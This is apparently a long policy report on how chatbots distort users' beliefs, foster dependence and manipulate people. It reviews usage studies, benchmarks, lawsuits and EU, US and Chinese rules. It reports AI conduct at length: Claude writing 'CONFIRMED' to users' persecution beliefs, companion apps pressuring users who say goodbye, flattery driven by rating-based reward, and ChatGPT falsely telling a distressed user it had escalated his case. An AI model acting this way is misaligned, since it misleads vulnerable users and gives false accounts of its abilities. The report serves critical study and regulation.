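| Value judgement | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

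The last column also includes harm in conversations with only moderate potential. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts, an abusive home or complete isolation. At these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

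The risk depended heavily on the subject. The model rated the potential as moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. If a developer checked a random sample, much of it would therefore be about code. Developers should sample personal subjects separately and report a rate for each.

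Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing with users and rarely by inventing facts. In some conversations it wrote "CONFIRMED" when users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt, which Claude could not know. The earlier requirement that a system tell users when its advice rests on one side of a story applies to these conversations.

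In the other two categories, users usually asked for the kind of response they received. Some asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the chatbot gave a verdict. Others asked for romantic messages and sent them unchanged, sometimes following instructions to wait three or four hours first. Some regretted sending them, saying "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. People regret only the harm they notice, and may not return to tell the chatbot about it, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low.

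### High ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average where users' actions or value judgements had gone wrong, partly because the researchers identified these cases by signs of regret.

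A developer therefore can't rely on ratings to reveal that a system is misleading people. Training on such ratings could also encourage social reward hacking, but these data do not prove that users gave a thumbs-up because of the harmful part of a conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring reply did not make such replies much more or less common.

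The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. There are several possible explanations:

- People talked more about risky subjects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects.
- New models behaved differently. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase took several months, whereas a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump.
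- Users became more willing to confide in Claude or ask it for advice as they got used to it.
- Different people left ratings. As models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about mistakes may have declined, leaving a larger share of personal conversations.

The researchers could not separate these explanations. A developer could isolate the model's contribution by sending the same messages to every release. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models for sycophancy this way and found no rise over time. This is some reason to suspect that users or raters changed more than the models did. But their messages came from decision tasks, and few of those tasks resemble a long conversation about a failing relationship.

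### What OpenAI reports about distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
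|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

By October 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*. At the same rates, 840,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would fall into each of the other groups. The rates may have changed because the models and their users have changed.

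Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If 5 users in every 10,000 have psychosis, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest will flag about 15 people, about ten of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases. Its figures can't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, but they do show that users will bring emergencies to a chatbot this widely used every day.

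OpenAI also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke the company's guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent in these areas. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a developer that reports a single compliance score should also publish the guidelines behind it.

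Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is a poor guide to the small group of heavy users, who are the most likely to need protection. OpenAI also said that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or stopped within five minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Many might have stopped anyway, which OpenAI could test by withholding the reminder from a random group.

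Outsiders can check some of these protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after parents link the accounts, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to work. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, parents may have no protection for the first few hours after linking an account, and OpenAI should tell them this in the app.

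### When users say goodbye

To test the earlier requirement that systems put no emotional pressure on people who want to leave, this report proposed scripting several hundred goodbyes and examining the replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a similar test of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged 200 replies from each app.

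| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, 37.4 per cent of replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative across the first five apps, or about 31 per cent with Flourish included. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

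The five apps responded manipulatively to about one goodbye in four, even excluding replies about leaving too soon, which may seem harmless because a friendly host might also say "You're leaving already?" Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. Its result doesn't prove that commercial pressure explains the other apps' behaviour. Chai and PolyBuzz both carry advertisements, yet Chai's rate of manipulative responses was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's.

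To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

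Curiosity and anger explained the extra activity, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. Three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and about 43 per cent were polite about it, even when the chatbot had grabbed them by the arm in the story. The "one more thing" message works by withholding what a person needs to know to decide whether to stay. Under the earlier test of repairing someone's reasoning, it counts as manipulation if people would leave once they knew what the chatbot was holding back.

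The researchers told these participants to say goodbye at the end of a paid session with a chatbot they didn't know. The experiment can't show whether such replies build a habit over months. In real use, only about 12 per cent of conversations on Flourish and 23 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained a goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so these tactics mostly reach the most engaged users.

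In another experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. Competition may therefore discourage the crudest tactics. It seems less likely to stop appeals to curiosity, which kept people longest, so a rule is still needed.

### Scoring models without human users

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Its 660 prompts are designed to provoke six dark patterns, the researchers' term for practices that manipulate users against their intentions. They tested 14 models from 2024 or earlier and found a dark pattern in 48 per cent of conversations. The most common was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text the user asked it to summarise or rephrase. It appeared in 79 per cent of the conversations designed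 to provoke it, compared with 77 per cent for attempts to build a false friendship and 13 per cent for sycophancy.

The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 48 per cent is not the rate in ordinary use. The sycophancy result also depends on the definition. Kran and colleagues looked for dishonesty that reinforced a user's existing beliefs. Cheng and colleagues counted how often models took the side of someone whom other people had blamed, and found it in about half of cases, so a developer could pass one test and fail the other. The choice of judge also matters. Of the three language models that marked the replies, Google's was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in its own model family.

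*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models support a person's ability to shape their own future. A language model wrote 500 messages for each of six behaviours, and another scored the models' replies, deducting points for faults.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1 |
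| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6 |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2 |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5 |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0 |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2 |

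Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would hide an important weakness. The scoring for "defer important decisions" is also open to dispute, because a model tends to lose points for recommending a course of action even when the user has asked for one. The earlier requirement that users control how much help they receive means that an adult who wants a full recommendation should be able to get it. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

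Benchmarks are most useful for comparing versions. Three of the Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24. Anthropic may have wanted a warmer assistant, or may not have noticed the change. Either way, a developer that runs the same test before each release can find such a drop and decide whether to accept it.

A test without human users can show how a model replies to a given message, but not how often real people send such messages or whether the replies affect them. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative cues in a model's replies poorly predicted how many people changed their minds. These two benchmarks also can't detect influence that builds up over weeks.

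Newer tests use longer conversations. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a language model plays users who grow more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 turns, and the researchers collected 800 such conversations with eight models. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tests companion apps with simulated users from groups at particular risk. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), human participants plan a trip or research a presentation with a chatbot that tries five dark patterns at set points. After each attempt, they make a choice that shows whether they followed the chatbot's lead.

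### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Individual cases can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and soon withdrew it. Its expert testers had doubts before the release, but OpenAI trusted its trial users instead. It had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy, so the experts had no measurement to support their doubts.

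OpenAI would probably have caught the problem if it had run the earlier flattery test on both the old and new versions. That test uses conflicts in which human readers blamed the writer. OpenAI says it has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

OpenAI suspects that training on thumbs-up clicks contributed to the flattery, but the episode does not prove that the training caused it, because the company made several changes at once. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train versions that differ in only one change. The withdrawal also does not show how many people made a bad decision because of the update.

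### Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT

In May 2025, ChatGPT led a man named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to contact the National Security Agency. The conversation ran to more than a million words over nearly a month. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

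When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he complained that this missed the point, he received a general message about AI errors.

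The requirement that a system signal when its advice is likely to be wrong applies here, but testers would have had to check it in very long conversations. They could script a user whose claims become gradually bolder over hundreds of messages, and see whether the system still challenges a claim it would have rejected in the first message. A separate requirement, that a system describe its own abilities accurately, would cover the false promises. Testers can have a distressed user ask the system to alert someone, then count the replies in which it claims an ability it lacks. The developer should also provide a way to report harm to a person who can act on it.

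The transcripts prove that ChatGPT made false statements to Brooks while he was in distress, but they can't show what would have happened to him without it, or how many users have similar experiences. Larger collections of such cases have the same limitation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people, most of whom came forward because they felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and leaves out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Researchers can use such a sample to study how delusions develop in conversation, but not to estimate how common they are.

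### A death and a settlement

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle.

Two of the protections that Xu, Ji and colleagues propose apply to such a case. The companion should not claim exclusive closeness, and it should interrupt in an emergency. Testers could script long, affectionate conversations in which a user who has given their age as 14 mentions wanting to die. The companion must then drop its role, direct the user to immediate help and not return to the story. Because the danger is great, a single failure should delay a release.

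Because the case was settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. Suicide usually has several causes, and even a verdict for his mother would have applied only to one family and one version of the product. Cases like this have already led to new laws, and lawmakers can require a precaution against an obvious danger without proof of what caused one death.

More lawsuits are under way, many of them against makers of general chatbots. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The courts have not yet tested the allegations in these complaints. If any of the suits goes far enough, the plaintiffs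 may obtain the company's training objectives and internal test results, which would show what it knew about these risks when it released its models.

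## Requirements in law, standards and developers' own rules

A family that sues over a chatbot must show what the chatbot did to a particular person. Lawmakers can ban a practice before anyone is hurt, and developers can promise to avoid it. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI, but only where significant harm is likely, and its proposals to cover less severe cases are not yet law. Two US states and China have focused on companion chatbots.

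### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. One of its prohibitions covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both mainly serve the principle against exploiting users. The ban on manipulation also protects cognitive agency, because it applies only where a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed other parts of the Act but did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

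*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulation to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use the system in the EU. The system must use one of the listed techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The resulting behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

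Under the guidelines, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden or intended, although philosophers dispute both points. The ban also covers attempts that people notice but can't resist. Despite the word "purposefully", it can apply when a system learned manipulative techniques from its training data and nobody intended the manipulation. The assistant that brought up a sister's failings to prolong a conversation could therefore meet the condition about technique, even though nobody at the company wrote the remark.

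The condition about harm is much harder to meet. *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend's voice to carry out a scam. The table compares this with a companion app that answers a goodbye by saying it wants to tell the user "one more thing", the tactic De Freitas and colleagues tested.

| Condition | Chatbot imitating a friend | Companion app delaying a goodbye |
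|---|---|---|
| Sold, supplied or used in the EU | Yes | Yes, if Europeans can use it |
| Listed technique | Deception | Probably manipulation, because the app withholds what the user needs in order to decide |
| Distorted decision | The victim sends money to a stranger | The user stays for about 98 seconds instead of 16 |
| Significant harm | Yes, if the loss is serious | Not from a single goodbye |

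The ban on exploiting vulnerability has a similar threshold. CMS gives as examples a toy that urges children to attempt increasingly risky challenges and a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The Act's list of vulnerabilities does not include grief or loneliness, so the widower with the companion app would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation. The guidelines support this route, since they describe manipulative techniques as often exploiting psychological weaknesses and a person's situation.

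Some influence falls outside the bans. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly and without coercion. According to DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines also permit "lawful persuasion", which can appeal to reason and emotions as long as it explains the system's objectives and functioning. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued from facts but concealed their goal, so they would not fit that description. The ban would still not apply to them unless significant harm was likely.

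National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amending law also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

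### Slow harm and the threshold

Critics argue that a threshold of significant harm misses damage that builds up slowly. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, working with the European consumer organisation BEUC, tested Replika, Character.ai and Snapchat's My AI. Their report, *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), concludes that Article 5 offers limited protection against such products. It is unclear which of the products' practices count as manipulative, and the harm requirement often excludes psychological harm. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* adds that some vulnerabilities emerge only through the interaction, so nobody can list them beforehand.

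The Act's definition of significant harm is broader than this criticism suggests, and the main obstacle is proof. Under recital 29, which explains the two bans, significant harm includes important effects on psychological health, and harm can accumulate over time. An authority can also act before any damage occurs, because reasonably likely harm is enough.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues illustrates how hard it would be to prove significant harm. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot, one extra person would come to want AI companionship more while liking it less, which is about 43,000 in a million users. But they found no measurable harm to emotional health, so an authority that relied on the trial would probably fail to show significant harm, even if some of those people were badly off a few years later.

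Lowering the threshold would make some penalties disproportionate. A pushy line in a sales chat is objectionable, but it hardly justifies removing a product from the market and fining the company 7 per cent of its turnover. The Commission wants authorities to interpret Article 5 narrowly because its prohibitions interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

It makes more sense to keep the threshold for the most severe penalties and add lighter rules that apply even when no one can prove harm. The guidelines allow this, since a company that complies with Article 5 must still obey consumer law. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, proposes that addictive design be presumed unfair if it removes the cues that prompt people to stop or relies on emotional profiling. Companies would then have to justify the feature,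 and regulators would not have to show that it had made anyone ill.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed rules of this lighter kind in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". An authority would not have to show significant harm.

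The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A companion app does something very similar when it answers a user's repeated goodbyes with new reasons to stay. Whether the rule would cover this may depend on whether a chatbot's reply counts as part of the interface. Lawmakers could settle that question by naming conversational replies in the text.

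Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company could therefore break the rules by keeping someone in a conversation, even if that person never bought anything. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer losses a year, a figure that includes the value of lost time. A delay of 82 seconds is trivial for one user, but customers lose a great deal of time in total when a company causes it millions of times.

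Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, streaks that reward daily visits and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted users to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, expects a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls tiresome and then blaming the law.

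She is right that the burden should not fall on users, because those most absorbed in a product seem unlikely to look for a switch that would make it less absorbing. Turning these features off by default would also leave adults free to choose, since anyone who enjoys a streak could turn it on in one step. The default should turn off streaks and messages that call users back but leave the tone of replies alone, because Kirk and colleagues found that a very cold chatbot can also upset people. Companies should not offer pleas not to leave, even as an optional setting, because they are manipulative.

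The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Existing consumer law refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This is closer to the vulnerability situations that Xu, Ji and colleagues describe. Bereavement could qualify. Feeling lonely for an evening probably would not, although many people turn to companion apps at such times.

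On pricing, the draft is narrower than the earlier requirement that a company must not change a user's terms because the user revealed a weakness. It would ban harmful personalised pricing only where the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and it would not require companies to collect extra data to find out. A shop may be able to say it did not know, but that is harder for a chatbot's maker if the customer has told the chatbot that their wife died.

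Other parts match the requirements for a fair relation more closely. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), users could cancel a subscription online in a few clicks, and a free trial could become a paid plan only if they actively accepted it. The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. None of these provisions would require a system to respect a user's own goals, so value alignment remains largely outside consumer law.

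### Emotional dependence and the KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act to strengthen protection for children. The act would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms, according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. It also includes rules for chatbots. The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU proposals to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, as *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes.

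Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sets out its main duties:

- Providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a system may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
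- Providers must assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring.
- Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently.

According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

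The rule on dependence addresses gradual harm that is hard to cover under Article 5. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after some months the child may turn to the companion before any person. Companies would have to predict this before release, and the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Article 14 also does not expressly cover training, where many of these habits start.

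An experiment could not settle the question, since nobody should randomly assign lonely children to a companion that seems likely to make them dependent. Regulators could make the duty more practical by naming behaviour that testers can look for. They could start with Roeingh's warning signs: a bot acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. Scripted conversations can reveal all three. Less obvious effects would show up only after release, and a company with a handful of employees can run an app that very many children use, so the exemption from monitoring seems unwise.

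Memory is a more difficult case. It makes a companion feel like someone who knows the child, and it lets a company build up sensitive information. But a system without memory might miss that a child talked about suicide the evening before, which explains the exception for safety. Keeping memory off by default could also weaken teaching, because a maths tutor that had no record of a pupil's mistakes on Monday would have to start again on Tuesday. The final law could allow memory for a stated learning task while keeping it off for personal conversation.

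Children can evade an age-based rule by lying about their age, and its protection ends when they turn 18. Xu, Ji and colleagues observe that people also learn which disclosures trigger restrictions. A teenager who discovers that mentioning loneliness makes the chatbot colder may stop mentioning it. That is another reason to apply the ban on pleas and claims of exclusive closeness to every user.

### Companion laws in California, New York and China

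New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table compares that draft with the two laws as passed.

| | California | New York | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs with human-like replies | Systems that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal conversation | Services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally |
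| Disclosure that it is AI | Where a reasonable person could take it for a human; always for known minors | At the start, and every three hours of continuous use | Prominently, and again when a user seems dependent |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | None beyond the repeated disclosure | A reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Dependence | No general duty | No general duty | No design that aims at dependence; intervention when users show signs of it |
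| Minors | Measures against sexual content | No separate rules | A special mode; a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Who checks | Injured users can sue | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to 15,000 dollars a day | Regulators; large services must assess their own safety |

Both American laws also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This is probably their most valuable provision, because it deals with an immediate danger and testers can check it with scripted conversations.

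Disclosure does much less. It protects people who might mistake software for a person, but an AI label did not make the chatbot less persuasive in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Article 50 of the AI Act imposes a similar disclosure duty, which the amending law did not delay, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Reminders after three hours of continuous use will rarely appear, since OpenAI's figures suggest that very few teenagers chat that long without a break. Someone who confides in an AI companion for an hour every night would never see one, though that person may be more attached than someone who spends one long Sunday on a school project. Continuous use is therefore the wrong thing to measure, and lawmakers could instead require a weekly summary of use that only the user sees.

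China's draft addresses dependence directly and would forbid services from obstructing users who want to leave. This ban resembles the earlier requirement on goodbyes and is easy to test. The duty to intervene when users are dependent is riskier, because a company has to monitor users' emotions to identify them. A government that can inspect the company may then gain access to those assessments. The guardrails that Xu, Ji and colleagues propose, such as discarding an assessment once the situation ends, would be essential.

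### Codes and standards

Some documents go beyond what the law requires, but companies can choose not to follow them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is the closest to binding. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the AI Office checks whether signatories follow it. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

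The code covers large-scale dangers, such as the use of a model to distort the beliefs of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A signatory could offer evidence like Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation in three countries. The code would not apply to a chatbot slowly talking one user out of seeing friends, but it might apply to a chatbot's habit that affected millions of users, if the developer treated it as a risk to the population.

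IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard on emulated empathy in 2024. It covers systems that recognise or simulate emotion, and says designers should consider the ethical effects throughout development. A company can adopt it without anyone checking the result, unless a customer or regulator demands proof. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It supports cognitive liberty as a principle, but mainly covers devices that record or alter brain activity and does not bind the states that adopted it.

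### What developers promise

Developers' own documents come closest to covering all three principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company wants the model to have. It permits Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It also says that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming and may be content to rely on Claude, but the case is different if they have said that they want to improve.

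Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does or give it a persona, but Anthropic's constitution bars them from turning it against users, for instance by having it create false urgency or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should not pursue an agenda of their own, whether through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts, and should not flatter users. In October 2025, OpenAI added that models should support people's ties with others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

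The two documents agree on most cases but differ on attachment. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every evening, sees her friends less often and says, after thinking it over, that she prefers it this way. Under Anthropic's test, her endorsement counts in favour of her reliance, although the constitution also says Claude should care about her having other support. OpenAI's rule gives more weight to her seeing her friends less. Under the KIDS Act, her preference would not matter if she were 15. For an adult, the endorsement test seems better, provided she answers after some time away from the chatbot.

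These promises are also in tension with the products. A company may instruct its model not to encourage reliance while adding memory, voices and reminders that make people come back. The documents mostly govern what the model writes, but the requirement not to select versions for engagement applies to the company. Every reply could comply with the developer's document even if the developer chose the more habit-forming of two models.

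There is little evidence that models follow such rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. The failures that Sharma et al. and Sturgeon et al. found in Claude date from 2025, before the current constitution, so they don't show how well models follow it now. Researchers could find out by running the same tests on later releases.

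A written rule may have little effect if training encourages the opposite behavior. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Anthropic's own scoring model did not reliably steer away from disempowering replies, so developers should check their scoring models, as well as their finished chatbots, against their published rules.

### Promises that outsiders can check

In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) argues that voluntary commitments will not be enough. She observes that chatbots have no duty of loyalty to their users, and that companies earn more by holding attention than by respecting it. A company can rewrite its own rules whenever they become inconvenient. If it keeps its promise, it can lose users to a competitor with a more flattering model.

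Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that companies are able to revise them within weeks, while the Digital Fairness Act may take years to apply. Voluntary rules can also cover matters that legislation handles badly, such as how much praise a poem deserves. These are good reasons to have both voluntary rules and legislation, but they don't answer Radsch's point about competition, so a legal minimum that binds every company is still needed.

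A published promise can also have legal force. Under the EU directive that the Digital Fairness Act would replace, a company may be misleading consumers if it says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. It is uncertain whether a document like Anthropic's constitution would count as such a code, and much of its language describes aims rather than firm commitments. A promise that a model will never plead with someone who says goodbye is firm enough and can be quickly verified by an outsider, but a promise to care about users' long-term well-being would be very hard to enforce.

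Other promises can't be checked without access that outsiders don't have. Nobody can tell from a model's replies alone whether the company chose it because it kept people talking. An auditor would have to see the training objectives, the results for the versions the company rejected and the reasons for the final choice. Someone other than the company should choose the auditor, who should be free to publish the findings. Users and researchers can do the rest of the checking, since anyone can script a conversation. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a prohibited practice can take the result to a national authority.

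## Human-centred design: what it contributes and where asking users falls short

Designers decide what a product remembers, how it opens a conversation and what counts as success before outsiders can check the product against a rule. They usually make these decisions using human-centred design.

### The cycle in ISO 9241-210

The international standard for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, which covers a product's whole life cycle. ISO published the current edition in 2019 and reviewed and confirmed it in 2025.

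Suppose the widower with the companion app tells it on Monday that he dreads the evenings. Should the app remember this and mention it on Tuesday? The company's designers could work through the four activities listed in driftsys' *ISO-9241-210*, a summary of the standard:

1. **Understand the context of use.** They interview widowed customers and learn that most open the app after dinner, and that some share a tablet with a grandchild.
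2. **Specify the user requirements.** One is that customers shouldn't have to explain their bereavement again every evening.
3. **Produce design solutions.** They build three versions. One forgets each conversation, one remembers the remark but waits for the customer to raise the subject, and one opens with "Was last night any easier?"
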